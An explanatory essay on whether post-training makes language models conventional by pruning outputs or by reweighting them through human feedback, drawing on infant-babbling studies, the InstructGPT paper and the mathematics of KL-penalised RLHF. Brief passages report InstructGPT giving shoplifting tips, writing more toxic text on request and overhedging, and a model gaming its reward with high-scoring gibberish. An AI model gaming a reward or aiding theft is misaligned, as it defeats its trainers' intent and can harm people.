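# How language models come to produce conventional output: human feedback compared with pruning

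## What pruning and learning from feedback each predict

A large language model is a program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given text. Developers first train it to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, a phase called pretraining that produces a base model. Everything else they do to the model is called post-training, which then turns the base model into the assistant that the public uses. A base model can continue a sermon, a police report or an online quarrel with similar fluency, but the assistant mostly keeps to conventional output, meaning text that most readers would find expected and socially appropriate in its setting.

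One common explanation of the change is that post-training prunes a wide space of possible outputs, much as infants supposedly babble the sounds of every language at first and then drop the ones they don't need. Another is that human feedback shifts probability among outputs, so a reply the base model rarely gave can become the usual one. The two are easy to confuse because both predict fewer crude jokes, but they differ on what happens to the remaining replies.

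### What a base model produces

As Lambert (2026) describes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a language model produces a text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the previous ones. A token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that after bad news "I'm" has a 20% chance of coming first, "so" a 30% chance of following it, and "sorry" a 50% chance after both. The opening "I'm so sorry" then has a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%.

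In this way, the model gives every possible reply to a prompt a probability, usually a tiny one. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over texts, and each reply is one draw from it. Someone who sends the same message a hundred times may get a hundred different replies. Asking what a model "would say" means asking how often it produces each kind of reply, and a screenshot of one reply is weak evidence of that.

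Nothing in pretraining marks a question as something that needs an answer. If requests of a certain form tend to appear in lists, such as on a worksheet, another request is a good prediction of what follows. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of its InstructGPT models, gives an example in which the older GPT-3 is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continues with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three similar requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. QSTN's *Guide*, for researchers who put survey questions to language models, describes a base model that was given a multiple-choice question about how to spend a quiet afternoon and continued with a remark about the percentage of people choosing each option. The guide says this is not an error, because base models learn to predict the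 next tokens.

Sometimes a model gives the right answer but keeps generating text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model, with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush and then the governor of Florida, and went on to an executive order, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

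Ruder continuations also come from the training text. A question on a forum may draw an argument about whether the question was stupid, and sad news may draw a joke. Language models learn from such exchanges, some of them written in what VentureBeat called "sometimes toxic communities". A base model will therefore give some probability to a quarrel or a crude joke, and presumably more when the prompt looks like a forum post. The probability differs from model to model and has to be measured. Base models have also changed since GPT-3. Lambert notes that better mixtures of data and extra training late in the process have made them more flexible, so describing them as pure autocompletion is most accurate for the older ones.

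### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on example replies, using the same next-word prediction as pretraining. It raises the probability of each token in the examples. Every example is a reply to imitate, so a crude joke becomes less likely only because other replies become more likely and the probabilities must add up to one.

A reward model is a separate model that scores replies as people would. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to give that reply the higher score. Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either reply, and a wider gap means they are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring one. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that developers ask for comparisons because people's absolute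 scores are hard to reconcile.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers add a KL penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. Without this penalty, according to Hugging Face, the model can start producing gibberish that scores well.

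Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. It has the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty. Lambert, who has used DPO on several published models, estimates that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The training algorithm can be the same as in RLHF, but the score contains no human opinion about tone.

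*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes training a model first with SFT on replies written by hired labelers, then on the labelers' rankings of its outputs. Lambert estimates that this took about 10,000 SFT examples and 100,000 preference comparisons. For Tülu 3, two years later, he gives about a million of each, plus roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. The SFT stage matters for any claim that "human feedback" made a model polite, because the labelers' own replies were already polite, and a model that has only imitated them may sound conventional before anyone ranks its outputs.

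The stages also differ in what the model can learn from them. SFT trains it token by token towards one particular reply. RLHF, as Lambert points out, works on whole replies and includes negative feedback, so a low score makes a reply less likely next time. If any stage prunes, it would probably be one that penalizes particular replies, as RLHF does. Whether RLHF does prune depends on what happens to the probabilities of the other replies.

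### Babble and prune

The pruning account takes its terms from *Babble* (2018), a post by the pseudonymous blogger alkjash on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post is about human thought and doesn't discuss language models. Alkjash describes composing a sentence in two steps. Babbling generates many candidate words at random, with only a weak, local filter that checks whether a word is the right part of speech and roughly fits the context. Pruning then applies a strong, global filter that checks whether the writer believes the sentence with that word in it and whether the whole thought reads smoothly. Either step can be improved separately, but someone whose filter is far better than their generator ends up with nothing to say.

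The sequel, *Prune* (alkjash, 2018), is more relevant to manners. It describes thoughts as a river running through a series of gates: one between the subconscious and conscious thought, another between thought and speech, and a third before writing. The gate before speech stops the "foolish or risqué thoughts", so a polite person thinks of the crude joke but holds it back. It is easy to see why people would apply this idea to a chatbot.

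To support the scheme, alkjash claims in *Babble* that infants can at first produce all the phonemes (the distinct speech sounds) of all human languages, and slowly prune them "via reinforcement learning", guided by the sounds that their parents make and respond to. The post cites no study for this, and the evidence on infants needs separate discussion. But the claim describes feedback as a cause of pruning, so the two are not simple alternatives. Feedback is a source of the training signal, and pruning is one form that the resulting change can take. A parent's response could remove a sound and leave everything else as it was, or could make one sound much more frequent than the others. A list of banned words also prunes without anybody's feedback on a particular reply, and SFT shifts probability without any ratings. Pruning should therefore be contrasted with reweighting, which means raising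 the probability of some outputs and lowering that of others without removing any.

Two objections from readers' comments on *Babble* also apply to language models. One reader argued that babble cannot be random, because random thoughts would almost never include anything worth keeping, and proposed that it comes from pattern matching. A base model clearly fits this description, since its distribution is very uneven before any filtering. Several readers also thought that a useful filter gradually becomes part of the generator, so that a practised speaker babbles better material to begin with. Post-training is more like this than like a separate filter on the output. It changes the model's own probabilities, and a finished model need not generate a joke and then block it with a separate component.

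### Three marks of pruning

In the strict sense, pruning sets some outputs' probability to zero and leaves the rest in their old proportions. (Engineers also use the word for deleting parts of a neural network to make it smaller, which is a different thing.) If $p(y)$ is the old probability of output $y$, and $Z$ is the total probability of everything kept, then the new probability is

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \text{ if } y \text{ is kept,} \qquad p'(y) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

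Such a change leaves three marks:

- Rejected outputs are gone.
- Kept outputs keep their relative odds.
- Nothing once negligible becomes common.

Every case below, from infants to toxic text, has to face the same three marks.

In an invented example, someone tells a base model that a parent has just died. The model continues the message as if it were a passage from a story in 50% of draws, produces an off-topic aside in 30%, makes a crude joke in 15%, and offers condolences in 5%. Pruning the joke leaves three kinds of reply that held 85% of the original probability, so each one's share is divided by 0.85.

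| Reply | Base model | After strict pruning of the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative continuation | 50% | 58.8% |
| Off-topic aside | 30% | 35.3% |
| Crude joke | 15% | 0% |
| Condolence | 5% | 5.9% |

Pruning has removed the offensive reply, but the model is still useless to the bereaved. It continues the story nearly three times in five. The condolence, the only conventional reply of the four, has gained less than one percentage point, and a narrative continuation is still ten times as likely. Pruning the aside as well would raise the condolence to 9.1%. The condolence becomes the usual reply only if pruning also removes the narrative continuation, which would leave it as the only reply.

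That last step shows a limit of the third mark. Pruning multiplies the probability of every surviving output by $1/Z$, which is large when pruning removes most of the distribution. A filter that removed 99% of the distribution could raise a reply's probability from 0.5% to 50%. So a rare reply becoming common is evidence against pruning only when a fair share of the old distribution remains. The relative odds of the surviving replies are the better test, because strict pruning preserves them however much it removes.

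Even comparing odds can mislead, because categories like "narrative continuation" contain many different texts. Suppose narrative continuations are ten times as likely as condolences, and a filter that judges texts one at a time rejects nine in ten of the narratives as callous but passes every condolence. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 1:1, which looks like reweighting, but the odds between any two surviving texts are unchanged. One therefore has to compare outputs at the level the filter works on, or at least know roughly what it rejects.

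Training can hardly leave the first mark if a reply counts as "gone" only when its probability is exactly zero. The last step of a standard language model's calculation turns every token's score into a positive probability, so no reply reaches zero unless a rule outside the model blocks it. For a trained model, "gone" has to mean that the reply doesn't appear in a great many samples and doesn't come back when the prompt changes, so a joke that returns when the user asks for one was only suppressed.

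Under reweighting, the probability that the bereaved user gets the joke could fall to a small fraction of 1% without reaching zero. The condolence could overtake the narrative continuation and become what nearly everyone sees, depending on how much better people rate it and on β. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation interpretation of post-training, in which developers draw out a base model's potential by amplifying its valuable behaviours. This is a form of reweighting, because amplifying the condolence, which the base model could already produce, changes its odds against every other response. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated only the post-training. The gain suggests how much potential the base model had, but a benchmark average doesn't show whether good answers became more likely or bad ones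 disappeared.

Strict pruning is easier to refute than reweighting, because a single well-measured change in the relative odds of the kept outputs would contradict it. Reweighting allows many more outcomes. If people rate the story, the aside and the condolence equally and detest the joke, feedback will push the joke's probability close to zero and leave the other three in roughly their old proportions. A distribution that looks pruned could therefore come from human feedback, if the raters objected to some outputs and had little preference among the rest.

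## Infant babbling, where the pruning account comes from

The idea that babies begin with every speech sound goes back to the linguist Roman Jakobson, whose 1941 monograph on child language came out in English in 1968. Alkjash's version, in which infants drop the sounds they don't need, is simpler than the original. *Studies on Child Language and Aphasia* (Jakobson, 1971) reprints an essay from about the same time as the monograph, which describes a babbling child who easily produces "the widest variety of sounds", including clicks, and then eliminates almost all of them when starting to say the first few words. Some of the lost sounds don't occur in the parents' language, but the child has to relearn the ones that do, and manages it "only after much effort". His examples of relearned sounds include velars (consonants made with the back of the tongue, such as k and g) and liquids (l and r).

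A child learning English may therefore lose k, which English needs, and have to learn it again. A filter that kept the useful sounds wouldn't do this. Reward also plays no part in Jakobson's explanation. He thought that once sounds have to carry meaning, the child needs a few that contrast sharply, and then adds the rest in a nearly fixed order. The loss he described was in speaking and could happen without affecting hearing. He mentions a Serbian researcher's son who said "tata" for "kaka" but could still hear the difference between them.

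### The sounds that infants make

Jakobson relied on diaries that parents and scholars kept of children's speech. For *From Babbling to Speech*, Vihman, Macken and colleagues (1985) instead recorded nine first-born children every week for seven months, starting at about nine months of age, and compared each child's babble with the same child's first words. If babbling and speech were separate systems, the two should have differed sharply.

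The children's words were close to their own babble. The researchers matched the children's words with other children's babble in 2,000 random arrangements, and none fitted as well as the true pairing for where in the mouth the children made their consonants. The match was weaker for syllable structure, where about 220 of the random arrangements fitted better than the true pairing. Three children used velars for about a third of their babbled consonants just before they began using words in earnest, and for a third or more in their earliest words. Five of the other six used no velars in their earliest words.

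The proportions of sounds did change, so a filter that left them alone might explain this continuity but not the change. Once the children were using words regularly, labials (consonants made with the lips, such as p, b and m) made up a larger share of words than of babble in all nine. The exotic sounds also didn't disappear when they were supposed to. Two of the children used a trill in their names for a duck and a fish. Trills also appeared in words like "vroom", but these are poor counterexamples because Jakobson had exempted imitations of noises.

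The idea that infants start with unlimited babbling has also lost support. De Boysson-Bardies and Vihman (1991) report in *Adaptation to Language* that researchers had replaced it with a view that stresses the constraints on what infants can produce, partly because of work by John Locke in 1983. In their own recordings of 20 infants, stops (consonants that briefly block the air, such as b, d and g) made up more than half of the consonants they counted in nearly every session.

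The repertoire also grows during the first year. According to *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication*, cries and short, quiet sounds dominate at first, a much wider range appears by about three months, and well-timed syllables of a consonant and a vowel appear by seven. "Ba" and "da" go from absent to common, which does not meet the third mark of pruning. Physical growth accounts for some of the change, so not all of it is evidence about learning, but an infant who starts with mostly cries has very little to prune.

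### The foreign contrasts that infants stop hearing

The claim of a broad starting point holds up much better for hearing. Werker and Tees (1984), in *Cross-language speech perception*, tested infants from English-speaking homes on two pairs of consonants that English doesn't distinguish. The Hindi pair is two t-like sounds made with the tongue in different positions. The pair from Thompson, a Salish language of British Columbia, is two k-like sounds made at different points at the back of the mouth.

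The infant sat on a parent's lap while a loudspeaker repeated one sound. When the sound changed, a toy animal lit up and moved, and the infant learned to turn towards it on hearing a change. To pass, an infant had to respond correctly to eight out of ten changes. Werker and Tees counted a failure only if the infant could tell "ba" from "da" both before and after the failed test, which helped to rule out boredom or discomfort as the cause.

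| Age | Passed on the Hindi pair | Passed on the Salish pair |
|---|---|---|
| 6–8 months | 11 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| 8–10 months | 8 of 12 | 8 of 14 |
| 10–12 months | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Many of the oldest infants didn't complete the test, partly because they preferred to go to the toy, which could have distorted the comparison. Werker and Tees therefore followed six cooperative infants over time. All six passed on both pairs at 6–8 months, and none passed on either at 10–12 months. Three infants from Hindi- or Thompson-speaking homes still passed on their own language's pair at 11–12 months. This control group was small, but the result suggests that the decline depends on which language a baby hears.

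This is the developmental finding most like pruning, since a broad ability shrinks to roughly what the surrounding language requires. But the broader ability is not entirely lost, since three of ten English-speaking adults passed the test on the Salish pair. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, also found that short exposure to a foreign language could help infants learn its contrasts, particularly with social interaction.

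The decline, moreover, is in the ability to hear a boundary between two sounds. Werker and Lalonde (1988), in *Cross-Language Speech Perception*, played adults a series of synthetic consonants that Hindi speakers divided into three categories and English speakers into only two. The English speakers could presumably hear every consonant, but they grouped two of the Hindi categories together. Merging categories is different from deleting an output. A pass-or-fail hearing test also doesn't measure relative odds, so it can't be used to check for the second mark of pruning.

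Infants don't need to be rewarded for this narrowing to happen, though responsive parents may speed it up. In *Narrowing Perceptual Sensitivity to the Native Language in Infancy*, infants appeared to show this narrowing by six months if they and their mothers responded closely to each other. The study was observational, so some other difference between the families could explain the result.

### How babbling drifts towards the parents' language

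Babbling also comes to resemble the language around the child. De Boysson-Bardies and Vihman recorded five infants each from French-, English-, Japanese- and Swedish-speaking homes, from nine months until each child said at least 25 words in a half-hour session. They counted labials, velars and dentals, defined broadly as consonants made with the tongue at or behind the teeth, such as t, d and n. The last column of the table divides the first percentage by the second.

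| Infants' language | Labials in babble | Dentals in babble | Labials per dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.4% | 39.7% | 1.24 |
| English | 42.4% | 36.3% | 1.17 |
| Japanese | 25.4% | 47.1% | 0.54 |
| Swedish | 18.2% | 56.7% | 0.32 |

French infants babbled the most labials, and the French words that children were attempting also contained the most, at 54.3% of consonants. The match is rough in the other languages. For example, Swedish infants babbled far fewer labials than the 33.5% in their target words would suggest. All four languages use both kinds of consonant, so an infant has no reason to discard either, yet the relative odds of the two kinds differ almost fourfold between French and Swedish infants.

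The sessions over time show that the English-learning infants' consonants changed, which differences between groups can't show. Counting babble and words together, labials fell from 55.9% to 39.6% of their consonants between the first session and the 25-word session, while dentals rose from 31.1% to 40.1%. Labials went from nearly twice as common as dentals to about equally common. Strict pruning would have preserved the ratio, unless the infants were dropping particular sounds within these broad categories. There were only five infants, and they differed widely at the start, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

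De Boysson-Bardies and Vihman describe the drift as selection from a range of possible sounds, and they explicitly don't claim that infants acquire new ones. The selection they measured is reweighting, not pruning, because it consists of using some sounds more often than others. The infants in each group also became more alike. Among the English learners, the standard deviation for labials fell from 22.9 to 9.8 percentage points. A group can therefore lose much of its variety while still using every broad class of consonant.

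### What mothers' responses change

None of this shows whether feedback, as opposed to listening, changes what a baby says. Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, tested this by controlling when mothers responded. They took the idea from songbirds. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* recounts that female cowbirds move a wing after a song they prefer, and that young males don't learn only by copying other males.

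The experiment involved 30 infants averaging eight months old. According to Science News' *Babble Rousers*, each mother and baby first played for ten minutes. During the next ten, half the mothers responded immediately to the baby's sounds by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, but without talking. The other mothers reacted in the same ways when instructed through headphones, usually when the baby hadn't just made a sound, so the two groups differed in the timing of the affection.

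The babies whose mothers responded promptly made more sounds, and their babbling became more mature almost at once. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* describes the change as an increase in fully voiced sounds and well-formed syllables. Since the mothers weren't speaking, the babies can't have been copying what they heard in those ten minutes.

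It is harder to explain why the babbling shifted toward better sounds. As Science News describes the instructions, the mothers responded to the baby's sounds in general, without singling out the mature ones, so they weren't doing the job of a reward model. If a smile only made the preceding sound more likely, smiling equally at everything would tend to increase babbling overall without favouring good syllables. Perhaps a baby who gets a response tries more difficult sounds that it could already make.

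In a second experiment, reported in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, Goldstein and Schwade (2008) had mothers of 9.5-month-olds speak either in response to babbling or out of step with it. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, the responsive mothers produced either a clear, resonant vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard the vowels in response to their babbling made more such vowels, and those who heard the words made more consonant–vowel syllables. Babies in the control group, whose mothers spoke out of step with their babbling, didn't take up the patterns they heard.

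The babies borrowed the form of their mothers' speech but not its particular sounds. A baby who heard "dada" might answer with more consonant–vowel syllables but use different consonants. Goldstein and Schwade describe these as new vocal forms, which would conflict with the third mark of pruning. However, many infants can already produce consonant–vowel syllables by this age, so it is safer to conclude only that feedback made the form more common. The form may not have been negligible before.

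The response need not come from a person. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes a later study by Goldstein in which some infants played with a toy car that rolled forward and made a vowel sound when they babbled. When the car stopped responding, these infants babbled more than any other group, including infants whose car had moved at random.

A pruning account of feedback requires someone to reject sounds, and nobody in these experiments did. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for similar rejection in transcripts of slightly older children talking with their parents. They found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether a remark was true and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. When one girl said "He a girl" about her mother, the mother agreed. The children learned grammar anyway. The study can't settle how infants choose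 their sounds, because it concerned grammar and because parents can also correct less directly, by repeating a sentence in its proper form. But it makes it doubtful that children come to speak conventionally mainly because adults disapprove of their mistakes.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A base model has learned from an enormous amount of conventional language before anyone rates its replies, so it can already produce a conventional condolence, which post-training then makes more likely. An eight-month-old has no conventional replies to reinforce and receives feedback while the ability to form syllables is still developing and the growth of the mouth and brain is changing the range of possible sounds.

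Much of the infant's adjustment also happens through listening. The loss of foreign contrasts depends on the language a baby hears, and the drift in babbling apparently does too. If these have a counterpart in a language model, it is pretraining, where nobody scores the output either. Alkjash describes infants as pruning sounds through reinforcement. This combines a narrowing that seems to come mostly from exposure with a kind of feedback that made babbling richer in the experiments.

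Infants and base models also start out broad for different reasons. A six-month-old can tell the Hindi consonants apart because it hasn't yet adapted to one language, while a base model gets its range from training on many kinds of text. The infant narrows as part of learning a language, but a model that could no longer write a sermon would have lost something it had learned.

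## InstructGPT: fine-tuning a language model on human ratings

OpenAI had people rank replies when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whereas the mothers in the babbling experiments responded to sounds without ranking them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the process. Far better models have replaced InstructGPT since 2022, but the paper gives enough detail about the raters, data and scores to compare the results with the three marks of pruning.

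### Forty labelers and three datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank replies and write their own replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time on the flagging and ranking, so the researchers' taste influenced what counted as a good reply before any training began. About three-quarters of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey were under 35. Their most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

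The labelers judged whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions suggested choosing the reply they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This is close to asking for conventional output, at least by the conventions of customer service. Even so, labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

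| Dataset | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What the labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A reply to imitate |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four replies yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The number of ranked pairs was therefore about ten times the number of prompts, well above Lambert's estimate of 100,000 comparisons. About 96% of the data was in English.

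After fine-tuning GPT-3 on the demonstrations, the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on the rankings. Finally, they fine-tuned the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The language model generated 256,000 replies in this stage. The KL penalty (β = 0.02) measured the distance from the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, not from GPT-3 itself. For the version that OpenAI calls InstructGPT, the researchers also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

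### What the labelers preferred

In 85% of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's. They also preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. These customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. A separate group of labelers who had produced no training data had much the same preferences.

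Putting a carefully chosen set of examples before the prompt closed part of the gap without any training, raising GPT-3's win rate against InstructGPT from 15% to 29%. GPT-3 could evidently write some of the replies that people wanted, but needed more help. Training on ratings also improved on imitation alone, since labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time.

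InstructGPT sometimes still continued a prompt as GPT-3 would. When a prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, about baking. InstructGPT wrote nearly the same baking step and then the list. One sample can't show how often this happened, but it fits the idea that training made useful answers more likely without removing the old continuations.

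A more troubling example is a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with similar questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave tips on shoplifting. The researchers attribute this to prioritizing helpfulness in the training data. A filter that only removed offensive replies would probably not have had this effect.

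Human feedback can evidently make a habit common in a form nobody wants. The researchers also suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. When asked what happens if a fast cannonball hits a pumpkin, it began its answer with the claim that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome.

### Toxic text and lost skills

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 5,000 openings of sentences and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher means more toxic:

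| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output and much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive output. Offensive text had become easier to obtain, whereas pruning should have removed rejected outputs. RLHF seems to have made the model better at following instructions. OpenAI had chosen to let the model comply with harmful requests, so these results don't show how a model trained to refuse would behave.

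The model trained only on demonstrations had the lowest score without an instruction, but this is less impressive because labelers also found its continuations the least plausible. The researchers suggest that it may have been writing very short or degenerate text.

Training also damaged skills unrelated to politeness. RLHF without added pretraining text lowered the score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, from GPT-3's 64.3 to 43.7, and the score for French-to-English translation from 38.9 to 24.2. Adding the pretraining text brought the scores back up to 59.9 and 34.3. Removing rude replies alone should not have hurt translation, so training must also have shifted probability among ordinary outputs.

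A larger KL penalty did not solve the problem. In a test on the smallest model, the researchers measured the penalty relative to GPT-3 and raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but the reading-comprehension scores still didn't fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, so nothing directly keeps the model close to its old distribution on other kinds of prompt.

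### How comparisons become scores

A ranking gives an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain that RLHF assumes people's choices reflect an underlying reward function. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If replies $a$ and $b$ have rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

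$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, so OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the rewards until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

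The reward model's loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the labeler's choice. The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred reply 3 points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores the preferred reply 3 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss.

If labelers rejected a reply in every comparison, its best-fitting reward would fall without limit. In practice, labelers disagree and training stops, so rewards stay finite. This affects whether rejected replies can disappear.

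### The distribution that RLHF aims for

Let $p(y)$ be the old probability of reply $y$ to a given prompt, and let $q(y)$ be its probability under a candidate new model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the aim of RLHF as choosing $q$ to maximize

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

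The sum containing $r(y)$ is the average reward. The sum multiplied by β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best $q$, define a new distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting that expression into $J(q)$ cancels the old distribution and leaves

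$$J(q) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p^*$. So the best new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose that in the bereavement example β = 1 and the rewards are 0 for both the narrative continuation and the aside, −2 for the crude joke and 3 for the condolence. These rewards are invented, like the original percentages. Multiplying each old percentage by $e^{r}$ and dividing the products by their total, 182.5, gives the new distribution.

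| Reply | Before | Reward | Multiplier | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative continuation | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 27.4% |
| Off-topic aside | 30% | 0 | 1 | 30.0 | 16.4% |
| Crude joke | 15% | −2 | 0.135 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| Condolence | 5% | 3 | 20.1 | 100.4 | 55.0% |

The condolence is now the usual reply, whereas strict pruning of the joke left it at 5.9%. The first two marks of pruning are absent. The joke still appears about once in 90 replies, and the other replies haven't all kept their relative odds, since a narrative continuation was ten times as likely as a condolence and is now half as likely. The narrative continuation and the aside keep their old ratio of 5 to 3 only because their rewards are equal. The example doesn't really test the third mark, because the condolence's original 5% chance wasn't negligible.

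The result depends on β. With β = 2, the condolence would rise only to 21%, and with β = 0.5 it would reach 96%. Korbak and colleagues point out that without any penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or replies if several tie. They call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

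### When reweighting becomes pruning

Korbak and colleagues also consider a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Following a 2021 paper by Khalifa and colleagues, they multiply the old probability of every reply by a factor $b(y)$, which is 0 for a reply that contains a curse and 1 for any other:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,b(y)}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of the clean replies, so this is the formula for strict pruning. The new distribution is the old one conditioned on the reply containing no curse. Korbak and colleagues present this formula as an alternative to exp(reward/β), but it is also a limiting case of it. If every permitted reply has a reward of 0, each has a multiplier of 1, and a forbidden reply's multiplier approaches 0 as its reward falls towards minus infinity.

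In the bereavement example, a reward of minus infinity for the joke and 0 for everything else reproduces the percentages that strict pruning gave. With a reward of −10 instead, the model would still produce the joke about once in 125,000 responses, a difference few tests would detect.

This makes pruning a special case of reweighting, in which the reward is infinitely low for some replies and equal for all the rest. The two accounts then differ mainly in the reward they assume. A rule against curses gives all clean replies the same reward. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several replies to each prompt, so they usually had to compare acceptable replies with each other as well as reject bad ones.

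OpenAI made equal rewards even less likely by dropping ties when it trained the reward model. The labeling interface encouraged labelers to mark replies of similar quality as tied. A tie is direct evidence that two replies deserve the same reward, and so should keep their old odds relative to each other. The reward model might still score such replies equally, but it would have to do so without that evidence.

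The connection can also be understood in Bayesian terms, as the paper's title suggests. The old distribution is the prior, or what one would expect before seeing any evidence, and the reward supplies the evidence. Suppose that a reply's reward is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, with β = 1. The best new distribution is then the old one conditioned on the reply being inoffensive. Each reply's old probability is multiplied by the probability that it is inoffensive, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If every reply is known to be either offensive or inoffensive, this is the same as strict pruning.

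### How far real training follows the formula

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 makes the exponent 50 times the reward. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, which corresponds to people preferring it 73% of the time, its odds relative to the other would be multiplied by about 5 × 10²¹. A model that reached this optimum would give nearly the same reply to a prompt every time. InstructGPT presumably stopped well short of it, since its training ended after a fixed number of replies. The formula also omits the term that OpenAI added to the objective for pretraining text.

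*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats the mathematical result as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It also reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In OpenAI's tests, human ratings were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or with β = 2. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI trained for a fixed length, and a run that stops early enough might need the penalty less.

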